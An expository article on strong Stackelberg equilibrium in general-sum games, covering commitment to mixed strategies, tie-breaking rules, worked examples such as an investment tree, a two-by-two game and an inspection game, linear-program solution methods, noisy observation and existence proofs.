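# Strong Stackelberg equilibrium in general-sum game trees: commitment, tie-breaking and the leader's unique value

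## Leaders, followers and game trees: the definitions

In game theory, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium is a solution concept for two-player games in which one player, the leader, commits to a plan before the other, the follower, chooses his. The follower sees the leader's plan and picks his best reply. The leader foresees this and picks the plan that leads to the best outcome for her. "Strong" means that when the follower has several equally good replies, he picks the one the leader prefers. The concept is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 described a market in which one firm sets its output before its rival.

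The leader's plan may include random choices. For example, a police force can announce how often it searches cars without revealing which cars it will search. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two programs built on this model. ARMOR schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigns US air marshals to flights. Such games are general-sum, meaning the two players' payoffs need not add up to a constant, so what helps one may also help the other.

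### A small game tree

A game consists of players, the moves open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how much each player likes each outcome. When chance or deliberate randomising affects the outcome, players care about their expected payoff, which is the average weighted by probability. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

Suppose the follower has some money. He can keep it, which gives (1, 1), or invest it with the leader. If he invests, the money grows and the leader can either share the proceeds, for (2, 2), or grab them, for (3, 0).

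```
Follower --- keep ------------------------ (1, 1)
    |
    +------- invest --- Leader --- share --- (2, 2)
                           |
                           +------ grab ---- (3, 0)
```

In an extensive-form game, or game tree, each branching is a decision point for either one player or chance, which moves with fixed probabilities. The payoffs are at the leaves. A player's strategy specifies a move for each of that player's decision points, even those that play may never reach.

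A player's best response to an opponent's strategy is a strategy that gives the player at least as much as any other would. If the leader is going to share, investing brings the follower 2 and keeping brings him 1, so his best response is to invest. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, such as "grab" and "keep". The follower doesn't invest in any Nash equilibrium, because the leader would then grab, and the follower would have done better to keep his money.

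Some Nash equilibria depend on behaviour at decision points that play never reaches. If the leader plans to share with probability 0.4, investing is worth only 0.8 to the follower, so he keeps the money. Her turn never comes, so her plan doesn't affect her payoff. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though she would do better to grab for certain if he did invest. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which is a part of the tree that starts at a single decision point and makes a game on its own. The only subgame perfect equilibrium here is "grab" and "keep", with payoffs (1, 1). Backward induction finds it by solving the last decision first and then working back towards the start.

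A tree can also show what a player does not know. Suppose the leader writes "share" or "grab" on a note and seals it in an envelope, and the follower chooses before it is opened. The payoffs stay the same, but the follower now has two decision points, one after each note, and cannot tell them apart. Decision points that a player cannot distinguish form an information set, and the player must behave the same way at all of them. Game theorists draw simultaneous moves this way. A subgame may not split an information set, so the only subgame of the sealed-note tree is the whole tree, and the plan of sharing with probability 0.4 satisfies subgame perfection after all.

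### Mixed and behavioural strategies

A player can randomise in a tree in two ways. A mixed strategy is one lottery over complete plans, drawn before play begins. A behavioural strategy is a separate lottery at each information set. The two are equivalent in the investment tree because the leader has only one decision.

Suppose a player moves left or right twice in succession, and her mixed strategy puts probability one half on "left both times" and one half on "right both times". If she remembers her first move, a behavioural strategy can reproduce this, because she can choose the first move with a fair coin and then repeat it. If she forgets, her second lottery cannot depend on her first move, so any behavioural strategy that can produce both matching pairs will sometimes produce a mismatch.

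Players have perfect recall if they never forget what they did or knew. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that under perfect recall every mixed strategy has a behavioural equivalent, which reaches each leaf with the same probability as the mixed strategy, whatever the opponent does. Marchesi, Farina and colleagues (2018), in *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium*, rely on this when they define commitment in game trees. The behavioural probability of an action at an information set is the probability that the player's plan contains both that action and her moves leading up to the set, divided by the probability that it contains those earlier moves. For "left" after "left" in the example, this gives ½ ÷ ½ = 1. If the divisor is zero, her own earlier moves rule out the information set, and any lottery over the actions there will do.

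### Committing before play

Commitment puts a new stage in front of the game. Events then run in this order:

1. The leader announces a strategy, lotteries included, and cannot revise it.
2. The follower observes the strategy, but not how its lotteries will fall.
3. The follower chooses a best response.
4. The two play the game, and each lottery falls when its turn comes.

"Leader" therefore means the player who commits, even if the other player moves first in the tree. In the investment game, the follower moves first, but the leader makes the announcement before play begins.

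Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, writes that the commitment must be absolute and that the follower must see it before he moves. A bare statement of intent achieves nothing, because a leader who promises to share but remains free to change her mind will grab once the money is in. The follower can work this out, so he keeps the money.

The leader's payoff can depend on whether the follower sees only her odds or also the result of her lottery. Suppose she commits to sharing with probability one half. If the follower sees only the odds, he expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 from investing, the same as from keeping his money. If he invests, she expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5. Now suppose she tosses a coin first and announces the result. On heads she will share, so he invests and she gets 2. On tails she will grab, so he keeps his money and she gets 1. Her average is 1.5, less than the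 2 she would get by committing to share outright. Conitzer makes the general point that randomly choosing which pure strategy (a plan without lotteries) to announce can never beat announcing the best one, whereas announcing a lottery sometimes can.

The leader must know the follower's payoffs to predict his response. The follower needs to know only his own payoffs and the leader's announced strategy, except when several responses are equally good for him. To break such a tie in her favor, he must also know which of those responses she prefers. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that he needs to know more in simultaneous play, because he must then infer her strategy from her payoffs.

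Adding the leader's announcement to the rules gives a larger game, the commitment game. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) defines a version in which the leader picks any mixed strategy x, and the follower's strategy is a function f that assigns a reply f(x) to every x she might announce. The game tree starts with infinitely many branches, one for each mixed strategy, each leading to a subgame. Subgame perfection therefore requires f(x) to be a best response to x for every x, including those the leader never announces.

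Many game theorists regard Stackelberg play as just the ordinary equilibrium of a different game, one with an infinite tree. Conitzer accepts that this is correct but thinks it hides too much. Nobody can write out that tree, and comparing commitment with no commitment means comparing two games instead of two solutions of the same game.

The definitions below take the roles of leader and follower as given, without explaining why one player gets to lead. Leonardos and Melolidakis treat this gap as a standing objection to the whole approach. In 1993, Hamilton and Slutsky proposed a preliminary stage in which the players' own choices determine who moves first, but Leonardos and Melolidakis doubt that adding another game, with its own rules, resolves the objection.

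### The strong and weak definitions

Write L(x, y) for the leader's expected payoff and F(x, y) for the follower's when she plays x and he plays y. Let BR(x) be the set of his best responses to x: all y for which F(x, y) ≥ F(x, y′) whatever alternative y′ he considers. The leader's payoff in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium is

**V(strong) = max { L(x, y) : y ∈ BR(x) }**

A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair of a leader strategy x and a follower strategy that gives the leader the highest payoff among all pairs in which the follower cannot do better against x by switching. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) expresses that payoff as two nested maxima, the outer over x and the inner over the follower's best responses, BR(x). The inner maximum breaks the follower's ties in the leader's favor.

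The weak version settles ties against the leader:

**V(weak) = sup over x of min { L(x, y) : y ∈ BR(x) }**

For each strategy x the leader might announce, her worst case is the lowest payoff she can get when the follower plays one of his best responses. She chooses x to make this worst case as high as possible. The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that none of these worst cases exceeds. It replaces the maximum because the leader may be able to get as close to it as she likes without reaching it, in which case no weak Stackelberg equilibrium exists. Some authors call the strong version optimistic and the weak one pessimistic.

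To apply both formulas to the investment tree, suppose the leader commits to sharing with probability p. The follower gets 2p if he invests and 1 if he keeps the money, so investing is a best response when p is at least ½ and keeping is one when p is at most ½. These ranges are the best-reply regions of "invest" and "keep", the sets of leader strategies against which each action is a best response. Both contain p = ½. The leader gets 1 if the follower keeps the money and 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p if the follower invests.

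| Leader shares with probability | Follower's best responses | Leader's payoff, ties in her favour | Leader's payoff, ties against her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | keep | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | keep or invest | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.51 | invest | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 1 | invest | 2 | 2 |

The strong Stackelberg equilibrium is p = ½ with the follower investing, and it is worth 2.5 to the leader. The weak value is also 2.5, but no p attains it. At p = ½ a follower who breaks ties against the leader keeps his money, and just above ½ he invests but the leader gets slightly less than 2.5. The leader can therefore secure the reply she wants by giving up a very small amount of payoff, which is the usual reason for assuming that the follower breaks ties in her favour. In some games she cannot do this, and the two values differ.

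The leader's strategy in this equilibrium is not a best response. Against a follower who invests, she would do best to grab for certain and take 3, as a Nash equilibrium would require. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy must be a best response to the other's, but the strong Stackelberg definition places this requirement only on the follower. The leader's x must give her at least as much as any alternative x′ would, given the follower's reply to x′. If she announced "grab", she would get 1, because the follower would keep his money.

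The leader's strong Stackelberg payoff is at least as high as her payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the same game, because every Nash equilibrium (x, y) has y in BR(x) and is therefore one of the pairs over which the strong maximum runs.

Published definitions differ slightly. Korzhyk and colleagues pair the leader's strategy with a complete response function and require ties to be broken in her favor for every commitment she could make. Marchesi and colleagues use a pair of strategies, as above, and also define a plain "Stackelberg equilibrium" that leaves the tie-breaking rule open. In the strong version, the leader's payoff must be at least as high as under any alternative commitment and any best response to it. In the plain version, each alternative commitment must have at least one best response that would leave her no better off.

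### From duopoly to the modern definition

Von Stackelberg's *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934) studied two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose the market price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one commits first, it produces 6, the other's best response is 3, the price falls to 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. The leading firm is again not playing a best response, since against an output of 3 it would earn 20.25 by producing 4.5. This market has no lotteries, and it has no ties because the follower always has exactly one best quantity.

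Commitment to a lottery over moves first appeared in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in the book that founded game theory, used an auxiliary "minorant" game to define rational play. As Leonardos and Melolidakis recount, the first player in it chooses a mixed strategy, and the second then chooses knowing that strategy but not its outcome. This is essentially the commitment game. A "majorant" game reverses the order, and von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the two games have the same value. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who announces "rock" will lose to paper, but announcing a probability of one third for each move gives the follower no advantage. How the follower breaks ties doesn't matter in zero-sum games, because replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader, so the strong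 and weak values coincide.

Conitzer concludes from this that the maximin strategy, which makes a player's worst case as good as possible, has two natural extensions to general-sum games, Nash equilibrium and optimal commitment. The two agree on zero-sum games but can differ on others, so neither has a better claim to be the successor to von Neumann's theory on that basis alone.

Ties became a problem once the concept moved to general-sum games, as in Simaan and Cruz's 1973 work. In *On generalized Stackelberg strategies* (1978), Leitmann allowed the follower more than one rational response and looked for a leader strategy that caps her cost whichever response he picks. Capping her cost guarantees her a minimum payoff, so this is the weak version. Korzhyk and colleagues nevertheless cite Leitmann for the strong version, and writers on security games often credit him with both.

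The same writers usually trace the names "strong" and "weak" to Michèle Breton, Abderrahmane Alj and Alain Haurie. Their article, *Sequential Stackelberg equilibria in two-person games* (1988), applies the idea to games that unfold over time and links it to Nash equilibrium in an associated extended game, much as the commitment game does for a single announcement. An earlier working paper, *Sequential Stackelberg E-Equilibria in Two-Person Games*, proves existence for equilibria in which players need only come within a small ε of their best, which suits problems where a supremum may not be attained. Neither abstract contains the two names, so the attribution rests on later custom.

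The full treatment of ties in finite games with mixed commitments is more recent. It began with von Stengel and Zamir's report *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), which they developed into *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010). They let the follower break ties in any way consistent with equilibrium and found that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval. In generic games, which have no exact coincidences among the payoffs, this interval is a single number.

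## A two-by-two game in which committing to a lottery beats every Nash equilibrium

Two actions per player are enough to show the benefit of committing to a lottery. In the game below, which Conitzer uses as his running example, the leader picks a row, up (U) or down (D), and the follower picks a column, left (L) or right (R). Without commitment, they choose simultaneously.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
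| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The follower wants to match the leader, playing L against U and R against D. The leader gets 1 if she plays U and, separately, 2 if he plays R. Whichever column he picks, U gives her exactly 1 more than D, so U strictly dominates D. A player who takes her opponent's choice as given never plays a strictly dominated action, so no Nash equilibrium puts any probability on D. The follower expects U and plays L, so the only Nash equilibrium is (U, L), which gives each player 1.

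If she can commit to D, he answers with R and the payoffs are (2, 1). Dominance compares the rows with the column held fixed, but under commitment the column depends on the row, so she is choosing between (U, L) and (D, R). Playing D instead of U lowers her payoff by 1, but moving him from L to R raises it by 2.

The leader does better by committing to a lottery than by committing to D. Suppose she commits to playing D with probability p. The follower expects 1 − p from L and p from R, so R is a best response once p reaches ½. When he plays R, her payoff is 3 − p, as in the investment game, and she again gets 2.5 at p = ½ if he breaks the tie in her favor. The two payoffs add up to 3 whenever he plays R, so replacing D with the even lottery moves half a unit from him to her. He gets ½, less than the 1 he gets in the Nash equilibrium.

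The best commitment in this game had to be a lottery. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that in non-degenerate games, where no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than actions played with positive probability, an optimal pure commitment and the follower's reply always form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the follower has a single best reply to a pure commitment. If another action would give the leader a higher payoff against that reply, she can gain by mixing in a little of it without changing his reply, so the pure commitment was not optimal. In this game, she can improve on D by adding U until its probability reaches one half.

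### One linear program for each column

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method for finding the best commitment in 2006. It uses linear programs, which maximise a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The leader's payoff as a whole is not linear in her probabilities, because it jumps when the follower switches columns, but it is linear within the best-reply region of any one column. The method takes the columns in turn:

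1. Assume that the follower plays column j.
2. Require the leader's probabilities to make j at least as good for him as every other column, to be non-negative and to add up to 1.
3. Maximise her expected payoff against j under these constraints.
4. After doing this for every column, pick the lottery with the highest maximum.

Let u and d be the probabilities of U and D. In the program for L, her payoff is u and the constraint is u ≥ d, so the maximum is 1, at u = 1. In the program for R, her payoff is 3u + 2d and the constraint is d ≥ u. Her payoff increases with u, which can be at most ½, so the maximum is 2.5. The second maximum is higher, so the even lottery with reply R is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

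If a column is never a best response, its program has no solution. At least one program has a solution, because every lottery the leader can commit to has a best response. No programs are needed for the follower's own lotteries, because he randomises only among columns that are equally good for him, and the leader does at least as well if he plays the one she likes most.

Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The method solves one linear program per column, so it also runs in polynomial time. One could instead approximate the answer by trying a grid of lotteries in the infinite commitment game, but with ten rows and probabilities in whole hundredths, the grid has more than four trillion points. Finding a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game also appears harder. Conitzer reports that no polynomial-time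 algorithm is known and that the problem is complete for a class called PPAD, which computer scientists generally take as a reason not to expect one.

### Comparison with Nash and correlated equilibria

The definition of the leader's strong Stackelberg payoff implies that it is at least as high as any Nash payoff. It is also at least as high as her payoff in any correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to obey, given that the other obeys. Suppose the mediator tells the follower to play column j. From this advice he can work out the probability of each row, and these probabilities form a leader strategy x(j). Since he is willing to obey, j is a best response to x(j). The leader could have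 committed to x(j), so her payoff in this case is at most her strong Stackelberg payoff. Her correlated equilibrium payoff is an average of her payoffs across these cases, so it cannot be higher.

Von Stengel and Zamir proved this result directly. Conitzer and Dmytro Korzhyk later obtained it by merging the separate linear programs into one. In the merged program, the leader chooses the mediator's distribution, and only the follower must be willing to obey. In the game above, the leader could put probability ½ on (U, R) and ½ on (D, R). The follower is then always told to play R and obeys because it is as good as L, so the leader gets 2.5. A correlated equilibrium also requires the leader to be willing to obey. She would never obey an instruction to play D, so the mediator cannot give one. If D is never played, the follower will not play R, and only (U, L) remains. Adding constraints to a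 maximisation cannot raise the maximum, and here it lowers the leader's payoff from 2.5 to 1.

### Is it a separate solution concept?

The view that Stackelberg play is just ordinary equilibrium in a different game is parsimonious, because commitment changes who moves when and what each player knows, and game trees already represent both. If the leader can commit only to pure actions, the game above becomes a tree with two branches, and backward induction gives (2, 1). The same reasoning applies when the leader can commit to lotteries. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the leader announces the even lottery and the follower answers R.

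The linear programs and the link with correlated equilibrium both illustrate Conitzer's objection that the infinite tree hides too much. Starting from the tree leads to grids of lotteries, but one can find the linear programs by starting from the payoff table. The link is also easy to see in the table, because the two sets of constraints differ only in whether they require the leader to obey.

He also argues from consistency, since game theorists commonly treat correlated equilibrium as a concept in its own right even though it is just a Nash equilibrium of a game with added signals. He raises a possible disanalogy, which is that one enlarged game covers every Stackelberg commitment, whereas different correlated equilibria may need different signals. He answers that the players could receive all the signals at once and ignore those that don't matter.

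These arguments concern convenience, since the two views make the same predictions. Conitzer recommends keeping both, and grants that the tree may offer the easiest justification of Stackelberg play in epistemic game theory, which studies what players must know and believe for a solution to make sense. The tree is also the natural way to study what happens when the follower observes the commitment incorrectly, because a faulty signal is a chance move, which the payoff table cannot represent.

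### When the follower may misread the action

Stackelberg models assume that the leader moves first and that the follower sees her move. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated the two assumptions by letting the follower observe the leader's action with a small chance of error. He concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, reproduces the payoffs of Bagwell's example. They differ from those of the U/D game only by constants that do not affect either player's choices, so the table above can be used for the argument.

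In this model the follower gets a signal about the leader's action but never sees the probabilities with which she chose it. With perfect signals, her best result is therefore the 2 she gets from D, instead of 2.5. Now suppose the signal is right with probability 0.95. If the leader plays D for certain in equilibrium, the follower expects this, so he attributes a "U" signal to error and plays R anyway. The leader can then switch to U without affecting his reply and collect 3, so D for certain cannot be an equilibrium. If she plays U for certain, he plays L after either signal, and she has no reason to change. This is the only pure-strategy equilibrium, and it gives her 1, even if the error probability is one in a million.

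A mixed equilibrium restores most of the advantage. In it, the leader plays D with probability 0.95, and the follower does not see the result of her lottery. He sees the signal "U" if she played D and the signal was wrong, or if she played U and the signal was right. Each case has probability 0.95 × 0.05, so after "U" he considers the two rows equally likely and is willing to randomise. After "D" he is almost sure she played D, so he plays R.

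His reply to "U" must also leave her willing to randomise. Let q be the probability that he plays R after "U". If she plays D, he plays R with probability 0.95 + 0.05q, and if she plays U, with probability 0.05 + 0.95q. Playing D therefore raises the probability of R by 0.9(1 − q). Since his playing R adds 2 to her payoff and her playing U adds 1, she is indifferent when 2 × 0.9(1 − q) = 1, which gives q = 4/9. Her payoff is 2 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 4/9), or about 1.94.

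The game has one more equilibrium, in which she rarely plays D:

| Equilibrium with 5% error | Probability of D | R after signal "D" | R after signal "U" | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0 | never | never | 1 | 1 |
| Low commitment | 0.05 | 5/9 | never | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| High commitment | 0.95 | always | 4/9 | 1.94 | 0.95 |

For an error rate ε, as Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, set out, the leader in the high-commitment equilibrium plays D with probability 1 − ε and the follower answers "U" with R with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). Her payoff works out at 2 − ε/(1 − 2ε), which approaches 2 as the error vanishes. Turocy's computations show that this equilibrium requires signals that are right at least three quarters of the time. (It also exists when they are wrong at least that often, since the follower can then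 read them in reverse.)

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) used the high-commitment equilibrium to argue that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. They also proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks this equilibrium. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) studied games with several leaders and followers. They found that, when payoffs are generic, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with small noise.

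The pure equilibrium still has the advantage of being strict, meaning that either player would lose by deviating. In the high-commitment equilibrium, the leader is indifferent between the rows, so she has no reason of her own to play D with probability exactly 0.95. If she played it slightly more often, the follower would answer both signals with R, and she would then want to switch to U.

Huck and Müller tested this with students in Berlin, using the same game with each unit worth 1.60 German marks. Three groups of 40 played five rounds, always with new partners, and the signals were wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time, depending on the group. With 1% error, the number of leaders choosing D rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% error it rose from 7 to 14, and in an additional ten-round session 9 of the 11 leaders chose D in each of the last three rounds. Followers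 who saw "D" played L in only 16 of 212 cases, whereas in the pure equilibrium they would always play L. With perfect signals, only 14 of 20 leaders chose D in the last round, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom.

The experiment is strong evidence against the pure equilibrium as a prediction for experienced players. It is weaker evidence for the mixed one, because leaders who mostly play D produce few "U" signals, which leaves few observations of how followers respond to them. Followers may simply have believed the signals. If so, with 10% error, D earns the leader 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and U earns her 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, so she should play D even if nobody has worked out an equilibrium.

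### Costly looks and small samples

Observation can also fail because it is costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including the usual quantity-setting duopoly, a small cost of observing the leader leaves equilibrium payoffs the same as if her action were hidden. The reason is similar to Bagwell's. A follower who is sure of the leader's action won't pay to observe it, and a leader who isn't observed has no reason to keep to that action. In the same study, the leader's advantage returns when players are only boundedly rational.

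The U/D game is an exception even with fully rational players. Suppose the follower can pay 0.05 to observe the leader's move accurately. If she plays D with probability 0.95, he gets 0.95 whether he pays to look and matches her move or plays R without looking. Suppose he looks half the time and otherwise plays R. If she plays D, he always plays R and she gets 2. If she plays U, she gets 1 when he looks and 3 when he doesn't, for an average of 2. These strategies form an equilibrium in which she keeps the whole value of a pure commitment. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium with the same property in contests where the follower can pay for a more precise signal.

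The follower cannot learn the leader's odds in any of these models, but she can get more than 2 only if he knows them. In security applications, the usual justification for assuming he does is that an attacker can watch the defender for a long time before acting. But a finite sample is unreliable when the commitment leaves the follower exactly indifferent. Suppose the leader plays D with probability ½, and the follower watches an odd number of past draws and plays R only if D came up more often. However many draws he sees, he plays R only half the time, and she expects ½ + 2 × ½ = 1.5. If she plays D with probability 0.6 and he sees 101 draws, he plays R about 98% of the time and she expects about 2.36.

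*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) makes the same point with another two-by-two game. The leader's payoff drops suddenly at the ideal commitment, so she should commit to a slightly different strategy when observations are limited. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, the follower's best response is the worst one for the leader, so his sampling errors can help her.

### Committing to a set of actions

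A leader may be able to rule out some actions without fixing the one she will take. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) gives her a menu of sets that together cover all her actions. She publicly picks one set, and then both players move simultaneously, with her choice limited to that set. She has full commitment if each set holds a single action, and none if the only set on the menu contains all her actions.

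In the U/D game, let the leader's action be the probability that she plays D. Because U dominates D, she will play D as rarely as her chosen range allows. Promising to play D at least half the time is therefore as good as promising to play it exactly half the time, while promising to play it at most 90% of the time gains her nothing. She gets at least 1 under any menu, because some set on it must allow her to play U for certain.

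Other games lack this protection. In one of their examples, two firms choose quantities x and y. The leader's profit is x − xy − 0.6x², and the follower's is y − xy − 0.6y². Without commitment, each firm produces 5/11 and earns about 0.124. With full commitment, the leader produces 1 and earns 0.4, because the follower stays out. Now suppose the menu has two sets. One contains the quantities above 1/8 and up to 1/3, and the other contains the rest.

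If she picks the second set, the follower may expect her to produce 1/8 and so produce about 0.73 himself. She would then like to produce about 0.23, but that quantity lies in the gap. Her best available quantity is 1/8, so his expectation is correct, and she earns only about 0.024. To avoid this, she picks the first set and produces 1/3, which earns her 0.081, about a third less than she would get without commitment.

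Bizzotto and colleagues prove that if the menu divides her actions into non-overlapping intervals, she always gets at least her lowest payoff without commitment. This result doesn't cover the example, because the second set there has a gap. Overlapping intervals can also hurt her in some games. She has the same guarantee if the menu includes the set of all her actions, since she can then decline to commit.

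The result also depends on the players' beliefs, because the duopoly has another equilibrium in which the leader picks the second set and both firms produce 5/11. If the players always played her preferred equilibrium after each choice of set, she would get at least her highest payoff without commitment. This assumption resembles the strong Stackelberg rule for ties but is more demanding, because it selects among whole equilibria and not just among replies that the follower finds equally good.

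Limited commitment and limited observation are closely related. Suppose the leader can take any action, but a mediator tells the follower only which set in a partition of her actions contains it. Bizzotto and colleagues show that the possible outcomes are the same as when she commits to one of those sets, under one condition on the follower's beliefs. Whichever set he is told, he must believe she took the action in it that is best for her given his reply. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies a related case from security, in which an attacker can observe only some aspects of the defender's action.

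## An inspector and an inspectee: why ties go the leader's way

The leader's payoff of 2.5 in the U/D game depends on the follower choosing R when L is just as good for him. To explain why she can count on this, von Stengel and Zamir use a game between an inspector, who leads, and an inspectee, who follows. The inspector chooses whether to inspect, and the inspectee chooses whether to comply with an agreement or cheat.

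| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **No inspection** | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |
| **Inspection** | −1, 0 | −6, −9 |

The inspector loses 1 if she inspects and the inspectee complies. If he cheats, she loses 10 if she misses it and 6 if she catches it, so she cares much more about preventing cheating than about catching it. He gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 9 if she catches him.

No pair of pure actions is a Nash equilibrium, because if she stays away he cheats, if he cheats she inspects, if she inspects he complies, and if he complies she stays away. In equilibrium both players must therefore randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. If she inspects with probability p, he gets (1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p from cheating and 0 from complying, so p = 1/10. If he cheats with probability q, she gets −10q from staying away and −(1 − q) − 6q = −1 − 5q from inspecting, so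 q = 1/5. Her equilibrium payoff is −2 and his is 0.

Suppose she commits to p. Complying is a best response when p is at least 1/10, and she then gets −p. Cheating is a best response when p is at most 1/10, and she then gets −10 + 4p, which is at most −9.6. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore p = 1/10 with the follower complying, which gives her −1/10.

The inspector inspects equally often in the Nash equilibrium and the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and the inspectee gets 0 in both. She gains 1.9 from commitment only because his reply changes. In the Nash equilibrium he has to cheat one time in five, because otherwise she would not be willing to inspect. Once committed, she keeps inspecting even though she expects him to comply and would get 0 instead of −1/10 by staying away.

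### The inducement argument

At p = 1/10 the follower has no reason of his own to prefer complying. He nevertheless complies in every subgame perfect equilibrium of the commitment game, for the following reasons:

1. Suppose he plans to cheat with probability c if she announces exactly 1/10. Both actions give him 0, so this is a best response for any c.
2. Announcing 1/10 then gives her −0.1 − 9.5c.
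3. If she announces 1/10 + e instead, for some small positive e, cheating gives him −10e. Complying is now his only best reply, and she gets −0.1 − e.
4. If c is positive, she does better with any e below 9.5c than by announcing 1/10.
5. But 1/10 + e is not her best announcement either, because 1/10 + e/2 is better. Announcing less than 1/10 gives her less than −9.6. She has no best announcement, so a positive c cannot be part of an equilibrium.
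6. If c is zero, announcing 1/10 gives her −0.1, and no other announcement gives her as much.

With c = 1/5, for example, the follower uses his Nash lottery and she gets −2. She could announce 0.11 and get −0.11.

A follower who plans to cheat at 1/10 is still playing a best response to every announcement, so the argument does not show that his plan is irrational. The plan fails in equilibrium only because it leaves the leader with no best announcement, which may seem a weak reason to rule it out. A real inspector who worried that he would cheat at 1/10 could announce 0.11 and not mind that 0.105 would have been slightly better. She would still get almost exactly her strong Stackelberg payoff, so the assumption about how the follower breaks the tie hardly matters for predicting that payoff, provided that he responds to small differences in his own payoff.

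In 1966 Michael Maschler studied an inspector who announces her lottery, and he postulated that an indifferent inspectee would act in her interest. This is an odd assumption about someone who would cheat for any positive gain. In 1991 Rudolf Avenhaus, Akira Okada and Shmuel Zamir derived the same behavior from subgame perfection instead of postulating it.

The ultimatum game works the same way. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. If he cares only about money, he accepts any positive amount and is indifferent when offered zero. If he planned to reject zero, the proposer would want to offer the smallest positive amount, but no such amount exists when she can divide the money as finely as she likes. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, she offers zero and he accepts.

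Both arguments rely on continuous choices. If the money comes in whole cents, the ultimatum game has another subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the responder rejects zero and the proposer offers one cent. Likewise, if the inspector can announce only whole percentages, the inspectee can cheat at 10% and comply from 11% upwards, which makes 11% the inspector's best announcement. The coarser the grid, the more the inspector can lose when the inspectee breaks the tie against her.

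### Why no weak equilibrium exists

If the follower breaks ties against the leader, the leader's payoff rises linearly from −10 at p = 0 to −9.6 at p = 1/10, where the follower is indifferent and still cheats. Just above p = 1/10 the payoff jumps to almost −0.1, then falls linearly to −1 at p = 1. The supremum is −0.1, but no p attains it, so this game, like the investment game, has a weak Stackelberg value but no weak Stackelberg equilibrium. Under the strong definition, the follower breaks the tie at p = 1/10 in the leader's favor, so the leader gets −0.1 there.

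### Why a strong equilibrium always exists in a finite game

Every game with finitely many pure strategies has a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. For each pure reply j, let X(j) be its best-reply region, the set of leader lotteries x with F(x, j) ≥ F(x, k) for every other reply k. The proof has four steps:

1. Each condition on x is a linear inequality that allows equality, and so are the conditions that make x a lottery. X(j) is therefore a closed polytope, a bounded set with flat sides that includes its own boundary.
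2. The follower has finitely many pure replies, so there are finitely many regions. Every lottery has a best reply, so together they cover all her lotteries and at least one is non-empty.
3. On X(j) the leader's payoff L(x, j) is linear in x. A linear function on a non-empty closed polytope attains its maximum, and it does so at a corner.
4. The largest of these finitely many maxima is the strong Stackelberg payoff. As with the linear programs, the follower's own lotteries cannot raise it.

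In the inspection game, the cheating region is the interval from 0 to 1/10, where the maximum is −9.6, and the complying region is the interval from 1/10 to 1, where the maximum is −0.1. Against a hostile follower, the leader can count on compliance only when p is strictly greater than 1/10. That interval excludes its left endpoint, so it is not closed, and step 3 fails.

In *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019), Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues remark that researchers accept the existence result without a clear reference. They prove it by solving one linear program per reply, much as above. They also give a more general proof that does not require the leader's payoff to be linear. The pairs (x, y) in which y is a best response to x form a closed and bounded set, and any continuous payoff attains a maximum on such a set.

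Corners also explain how common the inspector's predicament is. Bulinski and colleagues call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that gives the leader less. They prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, with probability one the optimal commitment is unique and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

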